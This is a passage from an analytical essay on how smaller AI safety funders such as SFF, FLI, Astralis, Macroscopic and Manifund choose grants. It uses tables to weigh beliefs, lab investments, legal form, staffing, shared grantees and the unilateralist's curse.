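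Tallinn is the clearest exception. In 2025 SFF recommended that his money go to MIRI, AI Lab Watch and the whistleblowers' group OAISIS, among others. If MIRI succeeded in halting the race to superhuman AI, shares in every frontier lab would probably collapse. The recommenders proposed these grants, but Tallinn could have reduced the amounts. He has also criticised the labs publicly, telling Manifold that their frontier experiments are "completely reckless". An investor mainly protecting his shares would be unlikely to do any of this.

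The three funders in this table that invested early in Anthropic support very different work, which suggests that their differences come mostly from other beliefs. Macroscopic's concern with suffering explains its grants for cooperative AI much better than its Anthropic shares do, and Schmidt favours academic science across its other programmes.

The bottom half of the table fits the simple account better, because the two funders that refuse lab money support policy work or outright opposition. But their aims could easily be the reason they refuse it. FLI wants to stop the labs, and a funder with that aim would refuse their money whether or not money influences anyone. Lab money also funds some pressure for regulation, such as Anthropic's $20m gift to Public First Action, although a company may favour rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can.

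Subtler influence is harder to rule out. Rules that bind every lab would hurt Anthropic's rivals as well as its shareholders, so an investor may find them easier to accept than a campaign against Anthropic alone. In his 2026 interview, Tallinn praised Anthropic's restraint, guessed that it runs more by consensus than other labs, and said he greatly respected Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind. He described OpenAI as probably "mostly a Sam show", referring to its chief executive, Sam Altman, but admitted that he knew little about the company. His greater warmth toward the two labs he had invested in may be bias, or he may have invested in them because he already thought better of their leaders.

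The labs' money could also influence funders through grantees who advise them. FAR.AI has a grant from the labs' fund and sits on the panel that advises SFC about disputed proposals. The grant may not affect its advice, but an applicant who criticizes the labs has no way to check.

Anthropic's planned share listing could provide a better test. Once early investors can sell, some will do so and others will keep their shares. If those who sold became noticeably more willing to fund criticism of Anthropic, while their funding for criticism of OpenAI or Google stayed the same, that would be good evidence that owning the shares had influenced their grants. Outsiders could make this comparison only if funders published both their holdings and their grants.

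## How far beliefs explain the grants

A funder's beliefs, where outsiders know them, are a better guide to what it supports than its shares in frontier labs, which are a poor guide. The table shows each funder's position on the four questions, with separate columns for confrontational and unconventional grantees because a funder may welcome one and avoid the other. An S marks a position the funder has stated, and an I marks one inferred from its grants or its dealings with others.

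| Funder | Research or policy | Field-building or direct work | Frontier labs | Confrontational grantees | Unconventional grantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | Both, with more for policy and advocacy (I) | Mostly direct work (I) | Tallinn invests in them and wants them restrained (S) | Yes, unless SFC expects harm (S) | Yes (S) |
| FLI | Mostly policy and advocacy (S) | Mostly direct work (I) | Opposes their race (S) | Campaigns in its own name (S) | Yes, such as religious groups (I) |
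| Longview | Both (S) | Both (S) | Tries to influence them (S) | Unknown | Yes, on digital minds (S) |
| Astralis | Mostly policy (S) | Both (S) | Refuses their money (S) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Macroscopic | Both (I) | Mostly direct work (I) | Invests in them (S) | Unknown | Yes, on AI welfare (S) |
| Schmidt Sciences | Research (S) | Mostly direct work (I) | Works with them (S) | None known (I) | Few (I) |
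| AI Safety Fund | Research (S) | Direct work (I) | Takes their money (S) | None known (I) | Unknown |
| ILIAD | Research (S) | Both (S) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (S) |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | Research (S) | Both, valuing career changes most (S) | Tries not to speed them up (S) | Unknown | Yes (S) |
| BlueDot | Unknown | Mostly field-building (S) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GTR | Both (S) | People over set projects (S) | Supports whistleblowers (I) | Unknown | Unknown |
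| Transformative AI Fund | Both (S) | Both, favouring new organisations (S) | Unknown | Unknown | A few (S) |
| Manifund | Regrantors decide (S) | Regrantors decide (S) | Prefers independent groups (S) | Regrantors decide (S) | Yes (I) |
| Lightcone Commons | Donors decide (S) | Donors decide (S) | Donors decide (S) | Donors decide (S) | Donors decide (S) |
| AISTOF | Some research, the rest unclear (I) | Unknown | Shares a fund with them (I) | Unknown | Unknown |

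Nine of the 15 funders give no clear sign of whether they would fund confrontation, far more than are unclear on any other question. A funder that publicly said yes could lose access to officials or labs, and one that said no could put off donors who want confrontation. These nine may therefore have strong views that they keep private.

In a few cases, funders' grants don't match their stated beliefs. Tallinn asks for labelling rules and veto committees, but none of SFF's 2025 recipients clearly worked on either. Harms thinks funders neglect theory, but only 15 percent of his first round went to a mathematical definition. GTR says it backs people, but its four known grantees are all organisations. According to Manifund, AI governance is the only AI programme that Macroscopic names, yet Macroscopic's largest known grants, from 2021, paid for technical research on cooperation. BlueDot began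 by teaching AI safety, but the ten projects it lists for founders to start with its seed money are all in biosecurity.

None of this is good evidence that a funder misstates its beliefs. Macroscopic may have changed its priorities over five years, GTR's known grantees predate its new fund, and BlueDot says that AI safety projects will follow. Harms received few theoretical proposals, and Tallinn let other people choose the grants.

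### Grantees that several funders share

Several organisations on SFF's 2025 list also have money from another smaller funder.

| Recipient | SFF in 2025 | Other smaller funder |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | $336,000 | Astralis, amount not published |
| Simon Institute | $400,000 | Astralis, amount not published |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $200,000 | Macroscopic, amount not published |
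| Forethought | $103,000 | Manifund regrantors, $365,000 |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | Manifund regrantors, $143,200 in 2023 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | Manifund regrantors, $135,000 |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | Manifund regrantors, $25,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | Manifund regrantors, $28,000 |

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) explains the foundation's interest in places like Singapore. It argues that countries other than the United States and China have real influence through chip supply, talent and diplomacy, and that AI will probably be safer if more democracies shape it. One of its examples is a meeting in Singapore where American, Chinese and other researchers worked on shared research priorities.

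SFF gives no reasons for its grants to the Singapore hub or the Simon Institute, and they may have differed. A recommender who wants Tallinn's speed limits could support the institute because a worldwide limit needs diplomats to negotiate it. Another could support the hub to bring more researchers into the field. The two grants may also have had different supporters within SFF. The Main Track recommended all of the institute's money, while $145,000 of the hub's came from the Fairness Track and the averaged recommender.

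Astralis and Macroscopic have different theories but collaborate on *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10m that Astralis runs. The call warns that AI could escape human control, and that a company, a state or a small group could use it to gain power that nobody can check. The second warning fits Macroscopic's fear of fanatics, while Astralis can support the same projects because it thinks funders neglect middle powers.

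Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez used the same platform to fund Forethought, but for different reasons. Nanda said he was paying for something close to policy work, and Perez said he was paying for help with technical research. Timaeus's funders differed in timing. Manifund's regrantors funded Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues before they had results, whereas SFF's 2025 recommenders could judge two years of work.

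Funders can also support the same group because of the terms one of them offers. Tallinn pledged to match gifts to Tarbell dollar for dollar, up to $200,000, until 30 June 2026. Manifund lists gifts to Tarbell from three regrantors, totaling $28,000 and all dated June 2026. Unless earlier gifts had used up the pledge, Tallinn matched them in full. A regrantor might have given to Tarbell because of the match, even while thinking another group slightly better.

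A grant reveals most about a funder's beliefs when funders with other beliefs would be unlikely to make it. Suppose an outsider thinks a funder is equally likely to favour international cooperation or field-building, and that cooperation funders have a 40 percent chance of supporting the Singapore hub and field-building funders a 30 percent chance. After seeing the grant, the outsider should put the chance that the funder favours cooperation at 57 percent, only slightly above the original 50. But if cooperation funders had a 20 percent chance of supporting some other project and field-building funders only a 1 percent chance, a grant to that project would raise the figure from 50 to 95 percent.

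### Gaps left by larger funders

Some regrantors do look for funding gaps. Four of them gave Apart Research, which turns technical people into safety researchers, about $115,000 in June 2025, when its funding was about to run out. One of the four, Gavin Leech, noted that several similar groups struggle to get institutional money. But Richard Ngo, who gave $100,000 of the total, said that a culture of hands-on experimentation was probably the best form of AI safety outreach, a reason that would hold even if Apart had plenty of money.

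SFF's grants fit the idea of gap-filling less well. Coefficient Giving also supports at least four of SFF's 2025 recipients (FAR.AI, GovAI, MATS and Timaeus), which received $2.24m, or 6.5 percent of the round. The full overlap is probably larger. One of SFF's 2026 recommenders complained that his colleagues paid too little attention to displacing Good Ventures' money, which suggests that the panel wasn't mainly looking for projects other funders had passed over.

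Timing can help show whether a funder's grants reflect its beliefs or a gap left by other funders. Macroscopic's founders worried about vast suffering years before Good Ventures stopped funding several areas in 2024, so that withdrawal cannot explain their interest in digital minds. It could partly explain Longview's. Good Ventures is now open to such work again, and if Longview keeps funding it after Good Ventures resumes large-scale funding, belief will be the better explanation.

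Beliefs also matter more when money is short. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a veteran SFF recommender recalls struggling to find worthy applications in 2021 but finding more good ones in 2025 than the round could support. A recommender who can't fund every application that looks sound needs a view about whether, for example, a research group or a campaign does more good.

### What legal form explains

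A funder's legal form explains why it doesn't make some grants, but it explains few of the differences between funders. FLI is a public charity, yet it runs the most visible campaign of any funder here. Tallinn's money also goes to organizations that aren't charities, since SFF's 2025 list includes the Center for AI Safety's political arm and companies such as Ovelle Bio and Seldon Labs. Schmidt Sciences could legally pay for policy research but chooses to spend mostly on science.

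The law matters more when donors give together. *Apply for funding* says that some Lightcone Commons donors can make only charitable grants, while others have no such limit. If only half of the donors fund a company, the others may like it just as much but be legally unable to fund it. Legal caution also discourages small funders from taking on difficult cases. Manifund once had to work out how far a charity could support someone who wanted to organise a movement for an AI moratorium, and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers gradually stopped considering grants that were awkward for their host organisation.

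Some omissions have even less to do with belief. Lightcone Commons says it is almost impossible to send money to Russia or India, so outsiders could not infer what its donors think of Indian groups from a lack of grants to them.

### Who applies and who chooses

Of the 88 recommendations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund published for 2025, 30 had the support of only one track and none from the averaged recommender. Seventeen of these came from the Freedom Track, ten from the Main Track and three from the Fairness Track. With different people on those tracks, about a third of the recipients might have received nothing. But most of these grants were small, and together they came to $4.52m, or 13 percent of the round.

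A larger group influences which applications those recommenders see. According to Manifund, about 40 people can approve SFF's Speculation Grants, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Their combined budget has grown from $4m to about $20m. To reach the main round, an applicant normally has to convince at least one of them.

The application form also affects which groups get funded. *SFF is very suboptimal* says SFF's form is exceptionally long and keeps some promising projects from applying. SFC replied that a shorter form would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete for attention with the careful ones. Both may be right. A long form favours organisations with staff to fill it in, so grants can lean towards established groups even if nobody who chose them prefers such groups. Lightcone Commons requires only four sections and lets its evaluators recommend groups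 that never applied, which should reduce that bias but may favour people the evaluators already know.

These choices weaken the link between the grants and the donor's beliefs. But when a donor hands over the decision, the grants still reflect the recommenders' beliefs about what works, as well as the donor's judgement about whom to trust.

### Small staffs and the size of grants

A funder with few staff can make a few large grants or many quick ones, but has trouble investigating hundreds of medium-sized requests. The table compares each funder's average grant size with Manifund's estimate of its AI safety staff. The last column shows the money each funder expects to give in 2026 divided by that staff estimate.

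| Funder | Grants or recipients | Average | Staff | Expected giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astralis, first 18 months | Over 15 | About $2m | 12 | $8m |
| Longview's Frontier AI Fund | 18 | $617,000 | 18 | $11m |
| SFF, 2025 | 88 | $390,000 | 10 | $6m |
| Schmidt's first programme | 27 | $370,000 | 2 | $10m |
| AISTOF, since 2023, by its own figures | Over 150 | About $200,000 | 1 | $40m |
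| Long-Term Future Fund, 2025 | 20 | $58,000 | 1, at its successor | $4m |
| Manifund, 2025 | 144 | $41,000 | 2 | $4m |
| BlueDot, to November 2026 | 1,276 | $7,200 | 1 | $11m |

Funders that make medium-sized grants rely on outside help. Manifund's regrantors do much of the evaluation. The Long-Term Future Fund used part-time managers, and their other work may partly explain the fund's sharp decline in 2025. This modestly supports the idea that a small staff can't sustain medium-sized grants for long.

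But staffing doesn't determine whether a funder makes large or small grants. Longview and BlueDot both expect to give about $11m per staff member, yet the average grant from Longview's Frontier AI Fund is about 85 times BlueDot's. BlueDot makes small grants because it thinks a few thousand dollars can start a career, and Longview makes large ones because it wants to investigate a few exceptional organisations closely. They may also have hired staff to suit those plans.

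Grant size is an even poorer guide to the kind of work a funder believes in. SFF's average grant in 2025 was almost the same size as Schmidt's, although SFF put far more into influencing governments and the public. Averages can also mislead about what a typical applicant receives. SFF's grants ranged from $15,950 to just over $2m, with a median of about $240,000.

A shortage of time may make beliefs more important. If each of SFF's 12 recommenders in 2026 had worked the suggested 30 hours, they would have recommended about $175,000 per hour of work. Some recommenders work much longer, but Mowshowitz still wrote of the two previous rounds that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". Many such heuristics are general beliefs about what tends to work, which recommenders have to rely on when they can't study an applicant closely.

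Beliefs seem to explain the kind of work a funder supports better than they explain which group gets the money or how much it gets. FLI's interest in public pressure and Schmidt's in academic science would be hard to predict from the funders' legal form, staff or position relative to Coefficient Giving. The difference between $289,000 and $400,000 on SFF's list could easily come from a matching rate, how much time a recommender had or another donor's contribution.

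### Whether many funders are better than one

If funders disagree about what works and nobody can yet show who is right, it makes sense for them to try different things. If the field had only one funder, and it wrongly dismissed theory or campaigns, that work would go unfunded. Having several funders also gives applicants another option when one fails. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, Lightcone Commons took over its live applications. But an academic who depended entirely on Schmidt in 2026 would have had to wait for its delayed decisions.

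There are fewer independent opinions than funders. Tallinn and Moskovitz finance both SFF and Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt's safety programme. Lowe Lundin, who moved from Astralis to the Transformative AI Fund, also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (Estonian World, 2026) describes Tallinn as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, which has received SFF money and advises SFC on disputed grants. People who share boards and panels learn from one another, but they are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

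#### Paying to evaluate the same project twice

Duplicated evaluation adds a fairly small cost for funders. If six of them each evaluated the same 200 applications at $4,000 per application, they would spend $4.8m in total, compared with $0.8m for a single funder. The extra $4m is less than 1 percent of what the smaller funders expect to give in 2026. Applicants may lose more. If each of the 200 applicants spent 20 hours on each of five extra applications, they would spend 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work.

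Funders have begun to share applications and evaluations. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for, so that other donors could use the work of the fund's recommenders. If every donor relied on the same evaluations, though, a single mistake could affect all of them.

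#### The unilateralist's curse

The more serious drawback of having many funders arises when a project could do harm. The unilateralist's curse affects separate funders just as it affects SFF's recommenders, and it gets worse as the number of funders grows.

Suppose 100 controversial projects apply for money. Eighty would do one unit of good each and 20 would do harm. Each funder backs half of the good projects and, by mistake, a fifth of the harmful ones. The funders judge independently, and any one of them can pay for a whole project.

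| Funders | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded | Net good if each harmful project does 1 unit of harm | Net good if it does 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 7 | 53 | 24 |
| 6 | 79 | 15 | 64 | 5 |
| 12 | 80 | 19 | 61 | −13 |

If a harmful project does as much harm as a good one does good, six funders do much better than one, because they fund 39 good projects that a single funder would have missed. If the harm is five times as large, two funders are best and 12 do more harm than good. So the case for many funders is strong for research that will at worst be useless, and weaker for work that could turn legislators against the whole field or speed up AI.

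Funders can avoid the curse if they learn from one another's refusals. In the example, a project that one funder likes and nobody else has examined has a 9 percent chance of being harmful. If five other funders have examined and refused it, the chance is 51 percent, even though the sixth funder likes it just as much. If the harm is five units, a funder should pay for the project in the first case and refuse it in the second.

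But a refusal is a warning to other funders only if it reflects a judgement about the project. Funders may also refuse because of their own legal form, a lack of staff or a wish to avoid publicity, and another funder who treated such a refusal as evidence of harm would turn away good work. Funders would therefore need to share their reasons as well as their decisions.

Beliefs explain the grants only in part. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, only SFC's staff and donors can see what each advisory organisation wrote about a grant. Tallinn and Moskovitz can therefore consider any objections when they give through Lightcone Commons, while other donors there may see only that a group still needs money. Lightcone Commons lets donors read almost all of its own evaluations before they commit anything, which offers some protection if evaluators write down their worries.

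Few such worries are on the public record. SFF marks a recommendation when a recommender wants to disown it publicly. In 2025 it marked two of the 88, Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology, which together accounted for 2 percent of the money. No recommender publicly disowned the grants to MIRI or Encode. Few recommenders may have thought any of the grants harmful, or most may have preferred to keep their objections private.
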